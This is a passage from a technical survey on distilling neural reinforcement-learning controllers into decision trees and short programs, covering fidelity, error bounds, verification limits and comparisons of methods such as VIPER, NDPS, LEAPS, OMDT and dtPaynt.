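The same effect occurs without images. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal trained teams of drones to capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. At each step, a drone moves to a neighbouring cell or stays still. It observes 14 numbers describing its position, its velocity, targets within two cells and how many neighbours it has. Drones up to eight cells apart also exchange messages, each one of 128 codes. The paper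 reports a success rate of about 74% for the neural teachers, but in a separate test they captured all three targets within the time limit in only 48% of episodes.

For teams of five, Farooq and Iqbal kept the depth limit at 15 and added groups of engineered features one after another.

| Inputs to the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 14 raw numbers | 78.2% |
| plus spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target | 89.4% |
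| plus communication features, such as the messages received | 94.7% |
| plus task features, such as the time left and the targets captured | 97.9% |

The features mattered much more than the size of the tree. With all the features, a tree of depth 10 reached 91.2%, well above the deeper tree trained on raw numbers. Increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised the number of leaves from about 1,800 to 4,200 but added only 0.4 points.

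Many of the added features bring in new information, so the experiment doesn't show that the raw numbers contained everything and the tree only needed them in a better form. The messages are the clearest case, since the teacher reads them and they aren't among the 14 numbers. The distance to the nearest target is also new whenever that target is more than two cells away. Other features, such as the distance to the edge of the grid, only re-express what the drone already observes. A fairer test of whether form matters would add only features of this kind.

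Farooq and Iqbal also distilled two kinds of teacher whose messages are lists of 64 continuous numbers instead of codes. Fidelity was only 84.7% and 86.3%, although the reported success rates of these teams are almost as high as with codes. Codes may suit a tree better because they are separate categories, but the teachers also differ in other ways, so the messages may not be the only reason for the lower fidelity.

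### Missing information and unusable information

The speed of a ball illustrates two problems a student can have with its inputs. A single frame doesn't contain the speed, so adding leaves to a tree can't help. Two frames contain it as the difference between two positions, and an axis-aligned tree with enough leaves can use it, but only by approximating the difference with many tests of single inputs.

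Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide*, make a related distinction precise for teachers that know the true state and students that see only observations such as images. After each observation, an ideal reasoner would hold a belief *b*, a probability for every possible state given everything observed so far. A real student works with an approximation $\tilde b$, because it remembers only a few frames or has learned imperfectly. If the student acts as the teacher would in a state drawn from $\tilde b$, then

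$$R_{\text{teacher}} - R_{\text{student}} \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\big] \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_t - \tilde b_t\rVert_1,$$

where *R* is the return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *T* is the horizon. The sum with the maximum measures missing information. It is zero when the observations always identify the state, and it grows by 1 for every step at which two states are equally likely. The other sum measures how badly the student uses the information it has. Better features, a longer memory or a richer class of students can reduce that sum only.

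Missing information does not reduce the student's reward if the teacher takes the same action in both of the states that the student confuses. Song and colleagues therefore give a tighter version of the bound that counts only uncertainty about the teacher's action.

How much missing information a longer memory can recover depends on the system. Suppose a sensor gives a misleading reading with a small probability δ at each step. If the system moves deterministically, earlier readings help correct a bad one, and the part of the bound due to missing information stays proportional to δ however long the episode is. If the state is completely randomized at every step, earlier readings are useless, and the difference between the teacher's behaviour and any student's can grow in proportion to δ*T* until it reaches a fixed limit.

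Song and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots with neural students that read images. When they added random noise to the motors of a humanoid, giving the students more frames did not improve distillation. More frames sometimes helped when a network was trained directly on the images, and direct training overtook distillation as the noise increased. A teacher trained with more motor noise than the student would face was sometimes better to copy, probably because it acts more consistently across similar states.

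Because these students are networks, the experiments don't test trees directly. But they suggest a check, which is to train a network on exactly the inputs that the tree receives. If the network does well, the inputs contain enough information, and the problem is the tree or how it was fitted. If the network also fails, the inputs may lack information, though poor training could produce the same result. By this check, imperfect perception did degrade the inputs on Boxing. For the drones, training a network on only the 14 raw numbers would show how much of the 19.7-point gain came from new information.

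### What a proof about named features leaves out

A proof about a tree has to model every feature that the tree tests. Farooq and Iqbal's verifier computes distances from grid positions, and it needs extra variables to store recent rewards and the last five actions. One feature comes from a neural component that sets the weight of each message. Farooq and Iqbal replaced this component with a lookup table over all 2,560 combinations of distance and message, and the table matches the network 96.2% of the time.

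No such table is possible for a camera, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10³⁰. Proofs therefore usually assume correct features, so a guarantee that the paddle never misses the ball holds only if the perception module always outputs the ball's true position.

Letting the tree read pixels wouldn't remove this gap. Bastani and colleagues point out that most proofs need a model of how the system moves, and that such a model describes positions and speeds anyway. Verifying a pixel tree would also require a model of which image the camera produces in each state.

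One reply is to bound the perception error and prove safety for every error within the bound. Bastani and colleagues took a step toward this in Pong by computing, at five game states, how far the features could change before the tree chose a different action. The distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and a perception error smaller than the distance at a given state would not change the action there. But any tree with more than one action has states right next to a boundary between actions, where even a tiny error can change the choice. A closed-loop proof has to show that both actions are safe at those states.

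The cost of this can be worked out for the one-variable system from the lower bounds. It multiplies deviations by *a*, disturbances have range *D*, and the state has to stay in an interval of width *W*. States that share an action can span at most (*W* − *D*)/*a*. If the measured state can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, a leaf that covers a width *w* of measurements has to be safe for true states across a width of *w* + 2ε. Only the two outermost leaves can be wider, since no true state lies beyond the edge of the permitted interval. Adding up the widths gives

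$$N \;\ge\; \frac{W - 2\varepsilon}{(W-D)/a - 2\varepsilon}.$$

For the pendulum's growing direction, with disturbances half as wide as the permitted interval, a tree with three leaves is enough if perception is perfect. The minimum rises to four leaves with perception errors of up to 10% of the interval's width, and to ten with errors of up to 20%. Above about 23%, no controller without memory works, including a tree of any size.

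Establishing the bound ε is the bigger obstacle. Tests on sample images show how large the errors usually are, but the proof requires a limit that holds for every image the camera might take. Detection errors can also be large. Grandien and colleagues' system gives a missing object the value zero, so an undetected ball can look like a ball at position zero. An error bound that covers such cases may have to be as wide as the screen.

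Another reply is to train a generative model of the camera, a network that turns a state and some random numbers into a realistic image. A verifier can then analyse the whole loop, from state to image to features to action to next state. The guarantee holds only for images that the generative model can produce, so it may not cover unusual lighting or a dirty lens. The verifier also has to analyse two neural networks at every step, the image generator and the perception module, even though the controller was distilled into a tree to avoid that kind of analysis.

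## Experiments on long tasks and on programs

Even a student with good inputs and enough leaves sometimes picks a wrong action, and it has more chances to do so in a longer episode. The harm from these mistakes depends largely on whether the student can recover from them.

### How the loss grows with the horizon

Take a task that pays a reward of 1 at each of *T* steps, and a teacher that collects all of it. A student fitted only to the teacher's own episodes picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and earns nothing from that step on. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1, and the chance of making it at that step is at most ε. The expected loss is therefore at most

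$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this bound, because the student has twice as many chances to make its first mistake and the average mistake does twice as much harm.

DAgger adds the student's own states to the training data, so ε can describe the error rate in the states the student visits. If a single wrong action reduces the return by at most *u* when the teacher takes over afterwards, the expected loss is at most *u*ε*T*, which grows only in proportion to the horizon as long as *u* stays fixed. The table compares the two cases for a student that errs at 1% of steps.

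| Horizon | Expected loss if the first mistake ends all reward | Largest expected loss if a mistake costs at most 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 50 |

If the student cannot recover from mistakes, lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by 70. At 1,000 steps, the student almost always fails long before the end, so the loss grows more slowly because it is already close to the maximum possible for a task of that length.

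The size of *u* depends on the task. In states where one mistake ends the episode, as when the pole in cart-pole is about to fall, *u* can be as large as the remaining horizon, and DAgger's bound then grows quadratically too. VIPER's weights help by concentrating the tree's leaves on these states. DAgger also makes the fitting harder, since a tree of the same size has to handle both recoveries and the teacher's usual path, so ε may rise.

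### What 97.9% fidelity means over 200 steps

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* distills neural drone controllers into decision trees. For teams of five, the trees agree with the networks in 97.9% of states, and an episode can last 200 steps. Each drone's tree therefore disagrees with its network an average of 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 times in a full-length episode. If the disagreements were independent, only 0.979²⁰⁰ = 1.4% of such episodes would have none. For all five drones together, the average is 21 disagreements, and fewer than one full-length episode in a billion would have none. For even one drone to complete 90% of these episodes without a disagreement, its tree would have to agree with its network in 99.95% of states.

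The disagreements actually cluster. Farooq and Iqbal found 68% of them in crowded areas, where a drone has at least three neighbours within communication range. Clustering leaves more episodes free of disagreements but doesn't change the average of 4.2.

Farooq and Iqbal wanted a guarantee for the networks, although their proof covers only the trees. They give a bound for this. If *p* is the verified probability that something bad happens when the trees are in control, *H* is the horizon and ε is the share of disagreements, then

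$$p_{\text{network}} \le p + H\varepsilon.$$

This holds because a tree and a network that start in the same state behave identically until they first disagree, and the chance that they disagree within *H* steps is at most *H*ε. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the network causes a crash every time they disagree.

The verified collision probability is 0.3%, so the bound for the networks is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420%. This bound is vacuous, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, because no probability can exceed 100%. Replacing *H*ε with the chance of at least one disagreement, assuming disagreements are independent, gives a bound of 98.9%, which is no more useful when the limit for collisions is 1%.

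The bound keeps the networks below that limit only if *H*ε is at most 0.7%. That allows one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions, or a fifth of that rate if the bound has to cover all five drones. Confirming even the one-drone rate with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independent test states with no disagreements, and Farooq and Iqbal's held-out set has 20,000.

They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with the values verified for the trees:

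| Event | Verified for the trees | Measured for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| A collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Capture of at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| A coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Capture of all three targets in 200 steps | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The collision figures are far closer than one would expect from the bound. Only 7% of the disagreements occur within two cells of another drone, so most cannot cause an immediate collision. The largest difference is in capturing all three targets, which takes the longest and gives small errors the most time to add up. But that task also depends heavily on communication in crowded areas, where the trees are least accurate, so the task's length may not be the cause.

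Simulation is only an estimate, and it applies to the random starting positions that Farooq and Iqbal tested.

### Trees that choose between learned skills

A controller can also make fewer mistakes by making fewer decisions. In *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a decision tree chooses a skill, such as moving towards the kettle, and a neural network then controls the motors for ten steps. The tree therefore makes only 28 decisions in a 280-step episode. If each decision had an independent 2.1% chance of being wrong, 55% of episodes would have no wrong decisions, compared with 0.3% for a tree that decides at every step.

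The method has three stages:

1. Cut recorded demonstrations into pieces of ten steps. Train one network to assign each piece to one of 8 or 16 skills, and another to reproduce the recorded actions from the skill and the current state.
2. Freeze the network that produces the actions. Train a soft tree by reinforcement learning to pick a skill every ten steps.
3. Run the soft tree, keep the more successful episodes, and fit an ordinary tree with 64 leaves to its choices using CART.

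Wen and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms that must complete several subtasks in one episode. In the two kitchen tasks, the arm must complete four subtasks in the right order, for example opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on a burner and switching on the light. The CALVIN task has four subtasks involving a drawer, a slider and two lights, and in the office task the arm puts objects into containers. The observations contain 21 to 97 numbers, and episodes last 280 to 360 steps.

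The flat tree in the table chooses motor commands directly at every step. CART fitted it to 1,000 episodes from the network with continuous skills. Each score is the average number of subtasks completed.

| Controller | Leaves | Kitchen A | Kitchen B | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that chooses from a continuous range of skills | – | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 |
| Network that chooses from a list of skills | – | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
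| Network without skills | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Flat tree | 949–998 | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Soft skill tree | 64 | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Distilled skill tree | 64 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

With 64 leaves, the distilled skill tree roughly matches or beats the best network, and does far better than flat trees with 15 times as many leaves. On the first kitchen task, even a tree of depth 3, with at most eight leaves, completed 3.03 subtasks on average. Part of the distilled tree's advantage over the soft tree comes from selecting good episodes. Without this selection, the distilled tree scored 2.42 on CALVIN. Flat trees fitted to selected episodes still scored only between 0.00 and 1.49, so selection does not explain their failure.

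The long horizon is only one possible explanation for the flat tree's low scores. The skill tree also has an easier output, one item from a short list instead of eight or nine continuous numbers, and the network handles all the fine movement. The flat tree had to approximate that movement with constant leaves, and it learned from the teacher's episodes alone, without the corrections that DAgger provides. Testing a skill tree that chose a new skill at every step would help to isolate the effect of the horizon, because the output and the network would stay the same.

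The skills also bring back the verification problem. The tree only selects the skill for each region of the state space, and a network produces the arm's movements. A proof that the arm never hits the cabinet would have to analyse this network at all 280 steps, and Wen and colleagues report no verification. One could instead prove a separate guarantee for each skill, for example that the arm safely gets from any state in one region to another region within ten steps. A solver could then combine these guarantees over the tree's 28 decisions. Each proof about the network would cover only ten steps, but every skill would need one for each region in which the tree uses it.

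### Short programs for a racing car

A program can handle a long task without a neural component. Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), the method Verma and colleagues used to find their cart-pole program, also produced controllers for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The car has 29 sensors, and the controller sets its steering and acceleration.

The programs are built from PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller has a target value for one sensor and calculates the error, the difference between the target and the reading. Its output is a weighted sum of the current error, the total of recent errors and the latest change. In NDPS, a program can have conditions that switch between several such controllers. One of the acceleration programs amounts to this:

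```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
error = target - engine_speed
acceleration = (3.97 * error
                + 0.01 * sum of the last five errors
                + 48.79 * (previous engine_speed - engine_speed))
```

The program sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. It uses only two of the 29 sensors, and neither detects a bend ahead, so it can't slow the car before reaching one.

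NDPS begins with a pool of programs that imitate the teacher and keeps the one that drives best. It then tries programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes their constants to match the teacher's actions as closely as possible. After each round it adds states from the new program's laps to its data, as in DAgger, and it stops when the return no longer improves. The search relies heavily on a sketch, a human-written template that restricts it to PID controllers and conditions. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

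| Controller | Lap time on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program found with the teacher's help | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| The same, but without conditions | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07 | none within twelve hours |

The program is 13% slower than its teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. Conditions help surprisingly little, saving six seconds on Aalborg, where a program without them is 55 seconds behind the teacher. The search allowed up to five nested conditions, so either more branches don't help much in this language or the search failed to find good ones.

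### How much of the gap belongs to the language

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of loss a "distillation gap". They repeated the racing experiment with 25 training runs per track, and fitted regression trees with a version of VIPER as well as programs with NDPS. They also introduced a method called PROPEL, which does not keep the teacher fixed, and used it to find programs in much the same language. These are the median lap times in seconds on the three tracks that the teacher usually finished:

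| Track | Teacher | Tree (VIPER) | Program (NDPS) | Program (PROPEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 | 84 | 108 | 94 |
| E-Road | 90 | 88 | 127 | 119 |
| Aalborg | 101 | 111 | 163 | 147 |

The NDPS programs are 37% to 62% slower than the teacher, while the trees are at most 9% slower and are slightly faster on E-Road. The task, teacher and race length are the same for both, so the programs' much larger slowdown must come from the program language or the search. A regression tree can have far more leaves than an NDPS program has branches, so these results are not evidence that trees are better at equal size.

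PROPEL's results partly separate the two explanations. Its programs close about half of the gap on G-Track, a fifth on E-Road and a quarter on Aalborg. That part of the gap arose because NDPS missed better programs that the language could express. The language accounts for at most the rest, since an even faster program may exist.

Distillation also copied the teacher's unreliability. On two harder tracks, the teacher crashed in 68% and 92% of training runs, and the trees and NDPS programs crashed at exactly the same rates.

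### Loops and memory on a grid

The racing programs run once per control step, from top to bottom. With loops, a single run of a program can control a whole episode, and its length need not grow with the number of steps. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, tested this with Karel, a robot on a grid that can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. It has sensors only for walls directly ahead, to the left and to the right, and for markers in its own cell. In one task it has to climb a staircase to a marker. Two lines are enough:

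```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left; move; turn right; move
```

Trivedi and colleagues' system, LEAPS, searches for programs instead of distilling a teacher. It first trains a neural network on random programs of up to 44 symbols (about 18 on average), so that every program corresponds to a point in a continuous space and programs with similar behaviour lie close together. For each new task, it then searches this space for a program with a high return. The table compares the programs it finds with VIPER's trees and with two kinds of network, on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells. A return of 1 means complete success.

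| Task | LEAPS program | VIPER tree | Network with Karel's sensors | Network that reads the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the stairs | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add markers to marked cells | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Collect markers from four corners | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Collect a marker from every cell | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
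| Collect markers along the walls of a house | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Trivedi and colleagues then ran the stair and maze programs on grids of 100 by 100 cells. The trees' returns fell to 0.00 and 0.10, but the same short programs still had a return of 1.00 on both tasks, because their loops repeat as many times as the much longer episodes require.

A lack of memory explains the tree's failure on the stairs better than an inability to represent loops, the explanation that Trivedi and colleagues give. Suppose each stair is one cell high and one cell deep. After the robot moves up beside a stair, the cells ahead and on both sides are clear, and it should turn right. After the turn, all three cells are clear again, but now it should move forward. A tree that tests only the current readings has to choose the same action in both situations, however many leaves it has.

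If the tree also has the robot's previous action as an input, three leaves are enough:

- If there is a wall ahead, turn left.
- If there is no wall ahead and the previous action was a move, turn right.
- Otherwise, move.

The tree fails on the stairs because of its inputs, and one extra input would fix it. The tree needs no loop of its own, because the control loop runs it again at every step. In a Karel program, the current position in the code does the same job as the extra input. After "move", the program continues with the next instruction, so it never confuses the two situations. The trees also copied teachers that did badly on several of these tasks, which would have kept their returns low even with the extra input.

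### Good programs that the search misses

LEAPS does poorly on the last three tasks in the table, although its language is expressive enough to solve them. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a working program by hand for the task of clearing every cell. It is longer and more complicated than most of the random programs in the training set, which may be why LEAPS did not find it. They also asked people with basic programming knowledge to improve LEAPS's programs for three of the tasks. Three edits per program raised the return by 97% on average, and five edits raised it by 125%.

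A later system, HPRL, combines several short programs into longer ones, so it can produce programs unlike those in LEAPS's training set. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, compared both systems with a much simpler method that needs no neural network at all:

1. Write a random program.
2. Create a number of variants, each by replacing a random part of the program with new random code.
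3. Run the variants, and switch to one with a higher return if there is one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no variant is better.

This method, called hill climbing, did at least as well as LEAPS and HPRL on the Karel tasks, including four harder ones introduced with HPRL. To find out why, Carvalho and colleagues ran hill climbing in both spaces from many random starting points. In the learned space, it was more likely to get stuck at a mediocre program with no better neighbour.

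A direct search with the same restrictions on program size got higher returns than LEAPS and HPRL, so the learned space had made good programs harder to find. The low returns of LEAPS and HPRL are therefore weak evidence of what programs in this language can do.

### Fairer comparisons with networks

Researchers often justify using programs by pointing to their success in situations that did not occur in training. NDPS's racing programs finished all four new tracks that Verma and colleagues tried, while the neural teachers crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited this and two similar comparisons. They suspected that something other than the use of neural networks had caused the failures.

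Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks in the racing experiment failed on new tracks because a network that learns to drive as fast as possible on an easy track never learns to slow down for sharp bends. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks. These were slower on the training tracks, taking 77 seconds per lap on the easier one, compared with 61 for the program. Training remained unreliable, and only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier track and four of 15 learned to finish Aalborg. But most of the networks that learned to finish their training track could also finish new ones. Of the 13 trained on the easier track, 76% finished one new track and 69% finished the other, and all four trained on Aalborg finished both of their new tracks.

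On the Karel tasks, a simple network was given the robot's sensor readings and, as an extra input, its previous action, which would also let a tree climb the stairs. The network reached a return of 1.00 on the stairs, the maze, the marker task and the four corners, on both small grids and 100 by 100 grids. LEAPS had done this only on the stairs and the maze. Clearing every cell was still difficult, with a return of 0.59 on small grids and 0.04 on large ones. The network learned from reward alone, but it would make a much better teacher for a tree than the networks in the original comparison.

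The third comparison involves a car that has to leave a parking space, with a smaller gap in the test than in training. The program is a state machine with a few modes, such as "forwards and left", and conditions for switching between them. Two of 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, while none of 15 networks did. But the networks solved more cases on average, 18% against 16% in the test and 86% against 26% in training. The better choice depends on whether one wants a few controllers that solve every test case or a higher average, and neither kind does well in the test.

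These findings remove much of the evidence that programs handle new situations better because they are programs. NDPS's programs may have finished the new tracks mainly because they drove slowly, and Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that these programs would also crash if they were better optimised for speed. The findings don't weaken the argument for programs as students that people can read and verify.

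### A task that seems to need a program

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should instead use test tasks that require a data structure, such as a stack (from which the newest item is taken first) or a queue. Their example is a maze with few walls, in which the robot detects only the neighbouring cells. In an ordinary Karel maze, the robot can follow the wall on its right without remembering where it has been. In the sparse maze, there is often no wall to follow, and finding the shortest path requires keeping track of visited cells.

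A network with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on mazes of 20 by 20 cells, had an average return of 0.09. To get a program for the same task, Rajabpour and colleagues used FunSearch, in which a language model (here Qwen 2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters) repeatedly proposes new versions of a Python program and a test run scores each one. After 21 rounds, the model had produced a breadth-first search, which uses a queue to explore cells in order of their distance from the start. This program had a return of 1.00 on the training size and on mazes of 100 by 100 cells.

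This comparison rests on a single run of FunSearch, and the language model had almost certainly seen breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, in its training data. A more serious weakness is that the search jumps between distant cells, as if the robot could continue from any cell it had already discovered. A real robot would have to travel back to that cell each time. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a proof of concept.

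If neural networks can't learn such tasks, distillation can't produce the program either, because a teacher with a return of 0.09 has no useful behavior to copy. The program would have to come from a search guided by reward or from a language model that can already produce the algorithm.

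## Experiments that change the training method and keep the tree size

When a distilled tree earns a lower return than its teacher, one way to test whether tree size is the cause is to look for a better tree of the same size. If another learner finds a tree with the same number of leaves and a higher return on the same task, at least the difference between the two trees' returns was due to the first learner. Failing to find a better tree doesn't show that size is the cause unless the search covered every tree of that size, which is possible only on small tasks.

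### How imitation wastes leaves

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line, with one exit at −8 and another at 20. Reaching an exit earns 100, minus 1 for every step. The path to the right is clear, but the path to the left is a broken bridge where the robot must step at one position, jump at the next, and so on. Any mistake on the bridge drops it into the water for a return of 0. The teacher takes the bridge and earns 92.

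Neighbouring positions on the bridge need different actions, so an axis-aligned tree needs eight leaves to copy the teacher. With four leaves, the closest copy is correct at six of the eight positions but earns 0, because it falls at the first position where it is wrong. A single-leaf tree that always goes right earns 80, although it disagrees with the teacher in every state the teacher visits.

More data would not lead the student to the better tree. If the student strayed one position to the right, the teacher would label that position "turn back", since the bridge is still the shorter way. VIPER's weights don't help either, because a mistake anywhere on the bridge loses nearly the whole return. The teacher's strategy, though the best for a controller of unlimited size, is a bad one for a tree with four leaves.

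A teacher's arbitrary choices can use up leaves too. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives the example of a two-by-two grid with the goal at the bottom right. At the goal, every action keeps the robot in place and earns 1 per step. A two-leaf tree that goes right in the left column and down in the right column is optimal. But if the teacher happens to choose "left" at the goal, it uses three actions, and a two-leaf tree can hold only two. The student may then learn to go left everywhere in the right column, so from the top right cell it moves back and forth along the top row and never reaches the goal.

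In one experiment, DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree less often when the teacher always broke ties in the same order. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree. If the teacher's values were exact, VIPER would give the goal a weight of zero, because all actions there are equally good. But the values were learned, so small differences between the actions presumably remained.

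### The best possible tree on small problems

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compute the best tree of a given depth without imitating anything. Their method, OMDT, needs a complete description of the task: every state, every transition probability and every reward. It starts from a standard way of solving such problems:

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r_{s,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a}.$$

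Here $x_{s,a}$ is how often the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, with a visit *t* steps ahead weighted by $\gamma^t$, and $r_{s,a}$ is the expected reward. The constraint makes the visits to a state equal the probability $p_0(s)$ that an episode starts there plus the arrivals from other states.

Vos and Verwer then add yes-or-no variables that describe a tree. Each inner node compares exactly one state variable with one threshold, and each leaf has exactly one action. If a state reaches a leaf, $x_{s,a}$ must be zero for every action except the leaf's. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver tracks the best tree so far and an upper limit on what any tree of that depth could achieve. When the two meet, the tree is provably optimal. The visit counts are the ones the tree itself would produce, so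 a leaf that covers only states the tree never reaches adds nothing to the total.

"Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes" compares OMDT with VIPER on 13 small tasks, at depth 3 (at most eight leaves) and with a two-hour time limit. VIPER's teacher was an exact optimal policy, so a weak teacher cannot explain any loss in return. The table shows seven of the tasks, with returns scaled so that a random controller scores 0 and the teacher scores 1.

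| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | Proved optimal at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | yes |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

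Where OMDT proved its tree optimal, we can separate the loss caused by the limit on tree size, which is the representation gap, from the loss caused by training. On the smallest frozen lake, where a robot has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes, VIPER's tree loses 0.33 compared with its teacher. The best tree with eight leaves loses 0.04, so training accounts for the other 0.29. On the 8-by-8 lake, the representation gap is 0.05 and training accounts for 0.12. OMDT did not prove its tree optimal on the 12-by-12 lake, but its tree is better than VIPER's by enough to show that training caused at least 0.49 of VIPER's loss of 0.81.

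OMDT did better than VIPER on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three, and did worse on two. It did worse on tic-tac-toe because the solver was far from finished after two hours. Eight leaves were often enough. For a robot crossing a three-dimensional grid, OMDT's eight-leaf tree performed as well as a 69-leaf tree that copied the optimal policy exactly.

Vos and Verwer blame imitation for VIPER's losses. Their best evidence is a map of 10,000 runs on the 12-by-12 lake. VIPER's tree has leaves that steer the robot through the right-hand side of the lake, which the teacher often visits and the student doesn't. It lacks the leaves needed to avoid holes on the left, where the student goes. DAgger and VIPER never discard states from earlier rounds, so the states the teacher often visits stay in the training data even when the student can't reach them.

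That explanation can't be right for XOR, where the perfect imitator would also be the best tree. The task rewards the correct answer to the two-variable sign problem, and a tree with four leaves can copy that answer exactly. VIPER's score of 0.34 corresponds to answering correctly about two-thirds of the time. VIPER falls short here because CART chooses its splits greedily, a weakness that a few spare leaves would have hidden. For the frozen lakes, computing and running the tree that best imitates the teacher would separate the two causes. If that tree also led the agent into the holes, the fault would lie with imitation rather than CART.

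### Faster searches and where they stop

OMDT puts the whole task into one large set of formulas, and tic-tac-toe alone takes 218,175 constraints. dtPaynt, the tool with which Andriushchenko and colleagues found their small trees, breaks the problem up:

1. Start with all trees of a given shape, and work out which actions at least one of them can take in each state.
2. Find the best policy that uses only those actions, whether or not it fits into a tree. No tree in the set can do better.
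3. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole set.
4. Otherwise, check with an SMT solver whether some tree in the set expresses the policy. If one does, it is the best tree in the set.
5. If none does, split the set in two and repeat the procedure on each half.

The solver can also identify a few states for which no single tree in the set can produce all the actions, which helps in choosing a good split.

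Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with OMDT on 21 models at tree depths from 1 to 8, with a 20-minute limit per run. On the ten smaller models, the tools performed about equally well, with OMDT slightly ahead on two. On the 11 larger models, which had up to 10,000 states, OMDT was never ahead, and on some it barely improved on random actions while dtPaynt came within 1% of the optimum. In most cases, both tools ran out of time before proving that no better tree exists.

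The number of leaves a task needs limits dtPaynt more than the number of states does. After 23 minutes on a Pac-Man model with 853,000 states, it found a seven-leaf tree that scores 0.76 on the same scale. An exact copy of the optimal policy had 145 leaves. Two other models, with 308,000 and about a million states, were trivial because a single leaf was optimal. But dtPaynt found no good small tree for a consensus protocol model with only 23,000 states, where the exact copy had 842 leaves. Working on one branch of that copy at a time, it reduced the tree to 453 leaves in an hour and kept 99% of the performance.

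Both tools need a complete model with a finite number of states. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) uses only a simulator to search for trees that control cart-pole, MountainCar and a pendulum. The search covers every tree that can be built from a fixed list of thresholds for each variable. With ten thresholds per variable, cart-pole has about 4 × 10¹³ full trees of depth 3, far too many to run.

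Most of those trees behave identically, which makes the search feasible. Suppose a tree tests whether a variable is at least 1, and during the run the smallest value that passed the test was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change the run, so the search skips to 3. For cart-pole at depth 2, this reduced the number of trees to run from 2.2 million to 49,000. The search also stops a run as soon as its tree can no longer beat the best one so far.

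At depth 3, increasing the number of thresholds per variable from five to 20 raised the search time from 6 to 446 seconds for MountainCar and from 7 to 366 seconds for the pendulum. Search times for cart-pole were erratic, at 1,420 seconds with ten thresholds but only ten seconds with 15, because the search with 15 soon found a tree that balanced the pole for all 10,000 steps and could stop. Raising the maximum number of leaves from four to seven made the cart-pole search about 400 times slower.

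The result is optimal only for the chosen thresholds and starting states, and the method requires a deterministic system with a few discrete actions. Demirović and colleagues didn't compare their trees with distilled ones, so their experiments don't measure how much distillation loses. But a finished search can prove that no tree of a given size using those thresholds solves the task, which no distillation experiment can do.

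### Training a tree on reward

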